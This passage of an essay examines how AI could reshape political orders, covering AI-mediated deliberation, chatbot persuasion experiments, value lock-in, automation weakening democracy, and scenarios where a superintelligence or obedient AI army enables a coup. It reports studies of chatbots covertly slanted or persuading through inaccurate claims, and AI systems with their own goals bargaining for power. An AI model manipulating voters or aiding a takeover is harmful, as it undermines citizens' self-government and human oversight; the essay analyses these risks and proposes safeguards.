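A team at Google DeepMind took a slower approach that kept people involved throughout. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote their opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafted several possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and combined the predicted rankings as in an election to choose a winner. The group then criticised the winning statement, and the system used the criticisms to improve it.

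The 5,734 participants in the experiments preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups was about eight percentage points higher on average after the process. The successful statements included dissenters' criticisms while still reflecting the majority view. The results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

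A preference of 56 to 44 is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not trained professionals. The system also didn't check whether what people wrote was true. Habermas might have objected that the participants never talked to each other, since he wanted people to be moved by one another's reasons, and here a machine handled all the reasons. Agreeing on a well-written paragraph about childcare is also easier than agreeing on who should pay for it.

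AI has since helped with much larger consultations. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, suggested and voted on ideas for the area's future, and software from Google's Jigsaw unit summarised the results. More than half of the roughly 4,000 ideas had the support of at least 80% of the people who voted on them. The exercise was advisory, so it didn't restructure anything. Tessler and Bakker went on to co-write *Full-Stack Alignment*. The handbook that Pournaras and colleagues introduce includes a chapter on testing whether language models can weigh arguments consistently and reasonably. In another chapter, Serge Sharoff suggests using AI to help people who don't know the vocabulary of public debate, because deliberation tends to favour those who do.

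None of this makes P much shorter, because people still need time to read a statement, think about it and object.

### Arguing about values inside an elite

In a state ruled by a few people, leaders argue about values mainly with each other. After Mao's death, for example, senior Chinese leaders disagreed for years about how much equality and central control to give up for economic growth. The citizens affected by these decisions had no vote on them.

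An autocracy could easily adopt the betting half of futarchy and write the formula for welfare itself, without asking voters. China has done something a little like this with its officials. In 2005 the economists Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou showed that provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted if their economies grew faster, though later researchers found that personal connections mattered more. Many local officials pursued growth and tolerated filthy air, because air quality didn't count toward promotion in the same way. City residents had been breathing that air for years when, at the end of 2013, the Communist Party told its personnel departments to stop judging officials by growth alone.

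AI could help a ruler apply a formula like this much more strictly, and it could also change the people who write it. Carl Shulman worries about a party that uses AI to raise its officials' loyalty scores, partly because of how this could affect the ruling group itself. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagines Iran's ruling clerics noticing that some AI systems weaken their users' faith and others strengthen it. They promote the second kind and use it themselves, so the clerics who make the next decision are more fervent and choose systems that go further still. Officials also compete to look more loyal than their rivals, which is how many groups became extreme long before AI. These processes could make a ruling group more extreme without anyone intending it.

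Closed regimes have sometimes changed because a doubter reached the top. Shulman's example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union although he thought much of the system was terrible, and who wouldn't use violence to hold the country together. That is broadly true, although Soviet troops did kill civilians in Tbilisi, Baku and Vilnius while he was in charge. Suppose that each new leader has a 1 in 20 chance of being a secret doubter. Over five successions, the chance of getting at least one is

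1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

If loyalty-tuned AI cut the chance to 1 in 1,000 each time, the figure would fall to about 0.5%, and the regime would lose one of its few ways of reconsidering its values.

### Value lock-in

Value lock-in means fixing one set of values in institutions or AI systems so that later reflection can no longer change it. People may do this to themselves, without a dictator. Shulman notes that almost nobody wants a service that openly promises to lie to them. Even the Soviet Communist Party called its newspaper *Pravda*, which means "truth". But people do enjoy news that flatters their side. A believer who is certain of a doctrine might conclude that an AI system that raises doubts about it is faulty, and ask for one that protects the faith. An AI companion could then shape what that person reads and whom they talk to throughout the day. One of its first effects might be to stop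 them from thinking about how it was set up.

Cheap AI labour would also help people defend beliefs that few experts support. Very few scientists will argue that the Earth is only a few thousand years old, but AI could write a great many polished arguments for that claim. Shulman thinks later technologies might let people make a commitment permanent by acting directly on the brain.

He expects all these uses of AI to make public understanding either much better or much worse. His best guess is that it will be much better, and that people will largely agree on empirical questions that have a true answer. His interviewer also found it reassuring that many people don't care deeply about any ideology, and that extremists in a free society would diverge from one another. But agreement on the facts would not prevent value lock-in. A ruler with perfect forecasts could still lock in cruel goals,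 and would be better at achieving them.

### Whose opinions would they be?

Shulman gave that hopeful estimate in 2024, before the largest experiments on whether AI can change people's political views. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the measured effect of television-style adverts in earlier elections. The pro-Trump version moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland moved voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate by around ten points.

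*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a much larger study by Kobi Hackenburg, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and instructing it to use a better strategy increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Summerfield also worked on the Habermas Machine, so he has helped show both that AI can bring people closer together and that it can push them in a direction someone else has chosen.

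These results are a problem for the idea that AI could settle questions of fact while people decide questions of value. The chatbots changed what people wanted from politics largely by telling them facts, or things that sounded like facts. If voters left questions of fact to AI, whoever controlled the AI could influence their votes on values without mentioning values.

AI can also influence priorities more directly. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to play a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Participants could discuss the budget with a chatbot, and some of the chatbots had a liberal or conservative slant that the researchers hadn't disclosed. After a few exchanges, people's budgets moved towards the chatbot's slant, even when it was opposed to their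 own party's. Futarchy's voters would face a similar choice when they set the weights in the formula.

Such experiments probably overstate the effect of a campaign chatbot, because the participants had agreed to talk to one, while most voters would ignore a chatbot from the other party. A shift of a few points on a scale rarely changes a vote, and some of the effect fades within weeks. Learning facts from a machine is not manipulation if the facts are true, and people have always taken opinions from newspapers, priests and friends.

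The assistants people already use for work and homework are a bigger concern than campaign chatbots. Rival campaigns can answer each other, and listeners know that both are trying to win. A slanted assistant would talk privately to supporters of every party, with no rival there to reply. Fisher and her colleagues found that participants who knew more about AI shifted their views somewhat less, so teaching people about AI may help a little. Outside tests of the most popular assistants for political slant would probably help more, since participants had no good way to test for slant themselves.

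## Whether a new political order would be good or bad in itself

A political order is the settled arrangement of who holds power in a society, how they pass it on and what limits it. Many people who argue about AI and government assume that a new order would be a disaster, and fewer assume it would be an improvement. Another view is that a new order would be neither good nor bad in itself, and people should judge it by how it treats those who live under it.

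### Orders made by old technology

The argument that a new political order would be neither good nor bad in itself starts with the origins of present ones. Samuel Hammond, in the second of his essays on AI for the Foundation for American Innovation, calls liberal democracy the byproduct of a "contingent technological equilibrium". Freedom in medieval Europe meant little more than not being a serf, and liberty was mainly a lord's right to run his own estate. Around the time printing spread, kings merged small territories into larger states with professional tax collectors and armies, and their neighbours had to copy them or risk conquest. Decades of war followed, until the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. This process led to individual rights, because only a strong central state could enforce the same law on lords and peasants.

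So the change that eventually led to rights for Europeans also led to the Thirty Years' War, which killed millions. Industrialisation also did both harm and good. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes it as a cataclysm that destroyed traditional ways of living and raised the threat of socialist revolution. He also says governments built the welfare state to head off that revolution.

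Smaller changes can also be good or bad. In 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt signed an executive order that let the army remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from their homes. In 1948 President Harry Truman used an executive order to begin ending racial segregation in the armed forces, a change that southern senators would probably have blocked. Letting one person decide quickly did great harm in the first case and a lot of good in the second. Requiring wider consent would not have helped the internees, because Congress backed Roosevelt's order with criminal penalties a month later.

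The history shows that nobody should treat the present order as the natural end point, but it could still be better than its rivals. Even if it arose by accident, that alone wouldn't be a reason to give it up, just as it would be a mistake to give up penicillin because Alexander Fleming discovered it by accident.

Technology may also favour some political orders over others. Risse, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy*, starts from an essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner, who rejected the idea that technology is neutral and its effects depend only on how people use it. Winner thought some technologies are flexible. A road network, for example, can be designed to connect a poor district or to cut it off. But he thought others almost require a certain kind of authority, as the atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command to be controlled safely.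 People can choose which order AI supports if it is like the road network, but they may have much less choice if it is more like the bomb.

### How many people should have to agree

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed a neutral way to choose between orders in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* summarises. They imagined people choosing the share k of the population that must agree to a decision, so as to minimise

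external costs(k) + decision costs(k)

External costs are those that others impose on you without your consent, and they fall to zero if everybody must agree. Decision costs are the time and effort spent bargaining, and they rise steeply as k, the share of people who must agree, approaches 100%. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to settle on something near majority rule.

Fast AI progress would let more go wrong during a month of bargaining, which favours requiring fewer people to agree on a decision. But AI would also let a small group do far more harm to everyone else, which favours requiring more. The best number probably depends on the decision. A few engineers should be able to order an urgent software repair, while a decision to arm AI systems ought to need much wider agreement than it does now.

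### Schneier's search for something else

In *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2023) treats every form of government as an information system that turns people's preferences into decisions and then collects feedback on how well those decisions work. He asks people to think in these terms instead of democracy versus autocracy. He argues that electing representatives was the best that eighteenth-century technology allowed. Travel was slow, so somebody had to go to the capital and pass laws in everyone else's name.

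In his view this system now fails because the rich and powerful find loopholes faster than anyone can close them, and because one mistake with a technology like AI could be catastrophic. He mentions several alternatives without endorsing them. Citizens chosen at random could study an issue and decide it. In "liquid democracy", people could give their vote to someone they trust, who would then cast one vote for each supporter. An AI system could vote for its owner thousands of times a day.

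Schneier then expresses doubts about that last idea. He says it would matter if people forgot how to run a democracy, even if it might not matter if they forgot how to drive. Like Habermas, he thinks people form their preferences by arguing, so they have no complete set of preferences for a machine to read. He calls it an "independent good" that humans stay in charge of government, even if an AI would produce better policy. He suspects that democracy will be followed by more democracy in a very different form.

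Schneier's talk is useful mainly for widening the range of political systems to consider. He admits that he hasn't thought about how to move from the present system to a new one, and that people would exploit any transition just as they exploit the present system. This is a serious gap, because people who find loopholes in the tax code would also try to influence the drafting of a new constitution.

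### Whether self-government matters for its own sake

The main objection to judging political orders only by their results is Schneier's view that democracy is an independent good. Philosophers distinguish democracy's instrumental value, which comes from what it produces, from its intrinsic value, which comes from the method itself.

The philosopher Jason Brennan denies that democracy has any intrinsic value. He compares it to a hammer, and thinks people are obliged to use a better hammer if they can find one. He suggests some form of epistocracy, in which people who know more about politics have more power. The idea goes back to Plato, and John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a common objection that any test of knowledge would favour people from similar backgrounds, who would share the same biases.

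Democracy also has a strong defence on instrumental grounds. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and they make up their minds independently, a large majority is very likely to be right. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 97.7% of the time. (The encyclopedia gives 99.97% for nearly the same example, which is too high.)

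AI advisers could weaken this defence even if they made each voter much more likely to be right. If all 10,001 people follow the same AI system and it is right 90% of the time, the majority is also right only 90% of the time. The electorate does worse than before because the voters now all make the same mistakes.

Many people think self-government has value beyond its results. If two countries had identical laws, incomes and freedoms, but citizens chose the laws in one and a wise ruler chose them in the other, these people would say the first country had something the second lacked. The philosopher Thomas Christiano explains this by arguing that people disagree about what is good for everyone and tend to favour their own interests, so only an equal say treats them as equals in a way they can all see.

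David Estlund, another philosopher, replied that a coin toss also treats everyone equally, but nobody wants to be governed by one. His example shows that results matter, but it is less convincing as proof that only results matter, because a coin toss treats people equally only by giving none of them a say.

Zsolt Kapelner sensibly holds that there are strong reasons to keep democratic institutions regardless of their results, because they let citizens relate to each other through mutual service, but that an emergency can outweigh those reasons. On this view, a country shouldn't give up self-government for slightly better tax policy. It might rightly suspend part of it to stop a catastrophe, but would then have a duty to its citizens to restore it.

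The objection protects only orders in which people govern themselves. A new order could hardly cost North Koreans their say.

### The risk in an untested order

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib object on more practical grounds that existing institutions have survived many predictions of their failure. They point out that Karl Marx correctly saw industrialisation pushing down wages and concentrating wealth, and concluded that capitalism was heading for crisis. He did not foresee how elected governments would respond. Goldstein and Salib defend markets and democracy even for a distant future with advanced AI and settlements in space, although they expect both to need updating, perhaps radically.

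They offer a simple comparison. Suppose a small group with good morals could seize power and steer society towards a future worth 50% of the best one possible, with a 20% chance of success. Democracy would certainly reach 45%. If a failed takeover is worth nothing, the takeover has an expected value of

0.2 × 50% = 10%

which is far worse than 45%, even though only the takeover could reach the higher figure. The numbers are invented, and someone who thinks democracy is heading for a catastrophe would put in much lower ones for it. But the sum does show why a beautiful description of a new order isn't enough to recommend it.

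Whether people can undo a failure matters even more. Suppose a new order has an even chance of making life better by one unit a year and an even chance of making it worse by three. If it lasts fifty years either way, the expected result is

0.5 × 50 × 1 − 0.5 × 50 × 3 = −50

If people can abandon a failure after five years, it becomes

0.5 × 50 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 × 3 = +17.5

A new political order is worth trying only if people can abandon it. Russians elected a constituent assembly in November 1917, but the Bolsheviks shut it down after one day in January 1918, and voters did not get another real choice for more than seventy years.

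### Is democracy a fad?

Some writers are not neutral and think the next political order will be bad unless people work hard to prevent it. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel made an early version of this case in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021). States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them have been dictatorships. Democracy has been common for only about two hundred years. Many trends have lasted that long and then reversed, including democracy in ancient Greece and witch-hunting in early modern Europe.

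Garfinkel estimated about an 80% chance that, if people are still around and largely govern themselves in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of them will live in proper democracies. A reader replied that staying nearer 50% would be wiser until somebody had counted how often such trends last. Garfinkel liked the idea of a database of such trends.

A crude rule from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gives a similar answer. If all you know is that something has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least F more is

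T / (T + F)

Democracy's chance of lasting another thousand years is 200/1,200, or about 17%, but its chance of lasting another twenty is 200/220, or about 91%. So the long record of dictatorship gives little reason to expect democracy to end within a few decades, and anyone who expects that needs an argument about what AI will change.

Garfinkel borrows an explanation from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson for why industrialisation favoured democracy. When wealth meant land, the rich had good reason to fear voters, who could divide up an estate without much loss. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrial owners also gained from the schools that voters wanted, and had more to fear from crowds in cities. Automation could reverse most of this. People without work could not threaten to strike, and they might demand radical redistribution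 from owners who gained nothing from educating them. Garfinkel therefore suspects that democracy is flourishing in a temporary period between industrialisation and full automation.

### Rulers who no longer need their people

von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews the research behind this worry. European countries passed many of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments needed soldiers and had to offer them something in return. They also needed citizens to pay taxes, and owners increasingly wanted educated workers. Drones could replace many of the soldiers, and AI could replace the workers.

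*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* (2026) also discusses cheap surveillance. At least 75 of 176 countries were already using AI for surveillance by 2019. The paper's central question is how many people have to cooperate before a government can use force. Even an automated army would need people for maintenance and supplies, but a ruler could use force with the cooperation of far fewer people.

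Strikes put less pressure on a government when human workers produce less of the country's output. If they produce 60% of it, a strike by half of them cuts output by roughly 30%. If they produce 5%, the same strike cuts output by roughly 2.5%, which a government could probably endure.

Carvalho gives the example of Japan's samurai, whose skill with swords stopped mattering once peasant conscripts had modern rifles. The government ended their stipends in 1876, and conscripts defeated the last big samurai rebellion a year later. Most Japanese people probably lost nothing by this, but the worry about AI is that nearly everyone would be in the samurai's position.

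The argument is weakest as an explanation of the past, because being useful to rulers has helped people win the vote but has been neither necessary nor enough. India gave every adult the vote in its 1950 constitution, when it was poor, largely agricultural and mostly illiterate. South Korea conscripted young men for decades under military rule. Von Knebel also finds little connection between democracy and heavily armed citizens, which counts against the idea that fear of revolt drove the whole process of democratization.

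It's also unclear whether people will become useless. Goldstein and Salib think human wages could rise if AI systems can't do all the valuable work available, though this argument fails if people and AI compete for scarce resources like energy. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, expects AI to create social tensions in rich democracies, but thinks economic growth and capable governments may limit the damage.

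Governments find it harder to withdraw a right than never to grant it. Most pensioners don't work or fight, yet elected governments court them because they vote. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one, though oil made it less dependent on ordinary taxpayers. Goldstein and Salib add that the Gulf monarchies are a poor guide, because those states own the oil, sell it abroad and need few citizens to pump it. A state that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on the owners to pay. If one company owned all the AI, voters could easily take its profits or regulate it heavily.

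This last reply assumes that the state could still make the company obey. It also shows only that a government would depend on the owners of AI, who may be few. The reply is much stronger if redistribution has given most people a stake in AI by the time they need one.

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory gives a reason to worry about timing. Elites who feared revolt could promise to share their wealth, but the poor would expect them to break the promise once the danger had passed. Giving the poor the vote made the promise believable. Automated policing might permanently remove the danger of revolt, and with it the elites' reason to make such promises. Goldstein and Salib reply that new weapons could make citizens more dangerous to rulers, and that AI systems with goals of their own might bargain for a share. Neither possibility is very comforting, since the first involves widespread weapons and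 the second might protect only the AI systems.

Carvalho treats the worst version, in which elites dismantle public education and see no reason to support a basic income, as an unlikely extreme. That seems about right for the near future. But von Knebel cites research finding that only a fifth of democracies that start sliding towards autocracy avoid a breakdown, so weaker support for democracy could still lead to one.

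### The "strong default" argument

*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* describes a slow loss of leverage, while *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (2026) describes a sudden one. ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Suppose the military research agency DARPA builds it first, and the head of the project decides to seize power. The president orders the army to capture the data centres, but the ASI defeats the army. Congress passes a law, but the project ignores it. From then on, democracy survives only if whoever controls the ASI allows it to.

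The problem in this argument is an ASI that does exactly what its controllers want, whether or not a dictatorship builds it first.

The argument's most doubtful step is the claim that one project would get so far ahead that nobody could resist it. Goldstein and Salib observe that no institution has ever had uncontested military and economic dominance over the world, and they see no obvious way for a democracy to produce one that does. Several companies now build models of roughly similar ability. However, a lead matters more when progress is faster. With AI's time horizon doubling every 3.6 months, a developer six months ahead has a horizon about three times as long as its rival's. If it doubled every month, the same lead would make the horizon 64 times as long.

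The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and remained a democracy. This is some reassurance, but a president can't use an atomic bomb to arrest a senator or read everyone's mail. The bombs also needed crews, engineers and officers, who could have refused to help with a coup. An artificial superintelligence could do all these jobs itself.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still a slave, because the master can change his mind. If Pettit is right, people who keep their rights only by a company's or general's permission have already lost something. This would be true even if those in control were decent, as many might be, and never took those rights away.

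The word "default" allows for two exceptions. AI might progress slowly enough and spread widely enough that no one gets a decisive lead. Or developers could build an ASI to protect democracy and refuse orders to end it, under laws that open its training to inspection before the trainers become too powerful to inspect. A follow-up essay, *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, still favors pausing frontier AI and treats other strategies as backup plans.

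### Shulman's safeguards

Shulman discussed the second way out in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He thinks democracies avoid coups because each side expects to do better by following the rules, and because soldiers may refuse to break them.

South Korea showed how much it matters whether soldiers obey. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Within about two and a half hours, 190 of its 300 members had got into the building and voted unanimously to end martial law. Many soldiers held back, and commanders failed to carry out orders to drag the members out. Yoon gave in before dawn. Obedient machines would have kept the members out of the building and prevented the vote.

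Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, and each would go along with a probability of 95%. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them do is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

If AI means a plotter needs only three people, the probability is about 86%. The first figure is too low because real officers watch what the others do, but a coup still becomes easier with each person the plotter no longer needs.

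Shulman tentatively suggests that elections might have to be more frequent. If change came ten times faster, Americans would need to choose a president about every five months to keep the same control. They would have much less time to learn what the government had done, and politicians would campaign almost constantly. Britain could shorten terms by an ordinary law, which would be much easier than amending the US Constitution. But Britain's Parliament repeatedly postponed elections in both world wars, so a government in an AI emergency might well ask for fewer of them. The House of Lords can still veto a bill that would extend a parliament beyond five years.

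Rival parties could also audit the AI systems together, much as the US Federal Election Commission has members from both parties. A single party can't credibly inspect an army that it might use against the other. But the commission needs four of its six members to agree and often deadlocks, and for much of 2020 it had too few members to act. An audit of AI forces would need a rule for when the auditors disagree, and the safest is that nobody deploys the system until they agree.

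Shulman thinks courts would have to review violations very quickly. When Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against him in eight weeks, and he gave them back. Eight weeks would be far too long to stop an attempt to take over an automated army. A judge could order an immediate halt and hear the full case later, but this would work only if the machines followed the order.

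The outcome therefore depends on the rules built into the AI forces. Shulman would have the forces refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers must, and resist illegal attempts to reprogram them. Otherwise, a general whose order they refused could reprogram them to obey. A large supermajority would have to approve the rules and any change to them, so that the party in power couldn't set or change them alone.

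It is hard to decide what is illegal. In several Latin American crises, the president and congress each claimed to be upholding the constitution, the courts were divided, and the army picked a side. An AI army would have to pick one too unless its rules specified whom to obey. Supermajority requirements also protect mistakes, because if a change needs a two-thirds vote, slightly more than a third of legislators can keep a dangerous rule in place. It would make sense to require agreement from far fewer people to switch the machines off than to give them new powers.

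Shulman's safeguards need laws, inspectors and reliable AI before automated forces exist, but governments have little reason to hurry while soldiers are still human. He also considers a ban on automated forces. But he thinks that in a world with thousands of robots for every person, an army without AI would be close to no army at all, so a ban would work only if countries could stop anyone who broke it.

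### What an autocracy could copy

Elections and independent courts have no real counterpart in an autocracy, but joint audits might. Dictators who are ousted are mostly removed by people close to them. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that insiders removed about two-thirds of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Even Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union, lost his job in 1964 when colleagues called him back from holiday and voted him out.

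A leader with an obedient AI army would have much less to fear from colleagues, so those colleagues have a strong interest in preventing the leader from getting one. They could insist that several of them approve any change to the army's rules, or split control between the party, the police and the military. Autocracies already divide their security forces for similar reasons.

But these arrangements are weak, because nobody outside the leadership can enforce them. China's 1982 constitution limited presidents to two terms, and the legislature removed the limit in 2018. The arrangements also protect members of the elite from each other but do little for everyone else. An automated army that answered to seven people instead of one would be safer for those seven, and somewhat safer for the public, since the seven might disagree about shooting protesters.

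### Judging a new order

People can judge a political order, whatever its name, by whether it can correct its errors, whether they can remove its rulers without bloodshed, and whether they can reverse the whole arrangement if it fails. Goldstein and Salib stress error correction because it requires so little of voters, who don't have to know the best policy in advance. Voters only need to notice that things are going badly and vote out whoever is in charge. Goldstein and Salib think error correction matters more when the future is harder to predict, because governments will then make more mistakes.

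| Possible order | Can it correct errors? | Can people remove its rulers? | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers that lapse after 30 days | Yes, at each renewal | Yes, if elections continue | Yes, by letting the powers lapse |
| Assemblies chosen by lot | Yes, if later assemblies can reconsider | Members leave anyway, but voters can't punish them | Yes, if an elected legislature can abolish them |
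| Futarchy, with betting markets choosing policy | Only errors that its measure of welfare includes | Yes, voters still elect those who define welfare | Yes, if the legislature keeps that power |
| One ruler with an obedient AI army | Only if the ruler wants to | No | No |
| A superintelligence that guards democracy permanently | Policies yes, its own design no | Human leaders yes, the AI no | No |

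An order could pass all of these tests and still treat a minority cruelly, as the United States did when it interned Japanese Americans in 1942. Congress didn't apologise to the surviving internees and grant them $20,000 each until 1988. Correction can also come too late to help, so an order facing rapid AI progress has to pass the first test quickly.

The last row of the table is the most awkward, because many people would welcome it. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* acknowledges that democracy is much better than totalitarianism, but that fixing it in place forever would rule out any better system people might discover later. A machine built in 1850 to preserve democracy might also have preserved the exclusion of women, who couldn't vote in national elections anywhere until 1893.

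A partial answer is to protect people's ability to change their government and leave the rest open. Edmund Burke, whom Carvalho quotes, thought a state needed some way to change in order to preserve itself. Germany's constitution takes a similar approach. No majority can abolish its basic commitments to democracy and human dignity, but Germans can amend most of the rest, and under the final article they could replace the whole document with one they freely choose.
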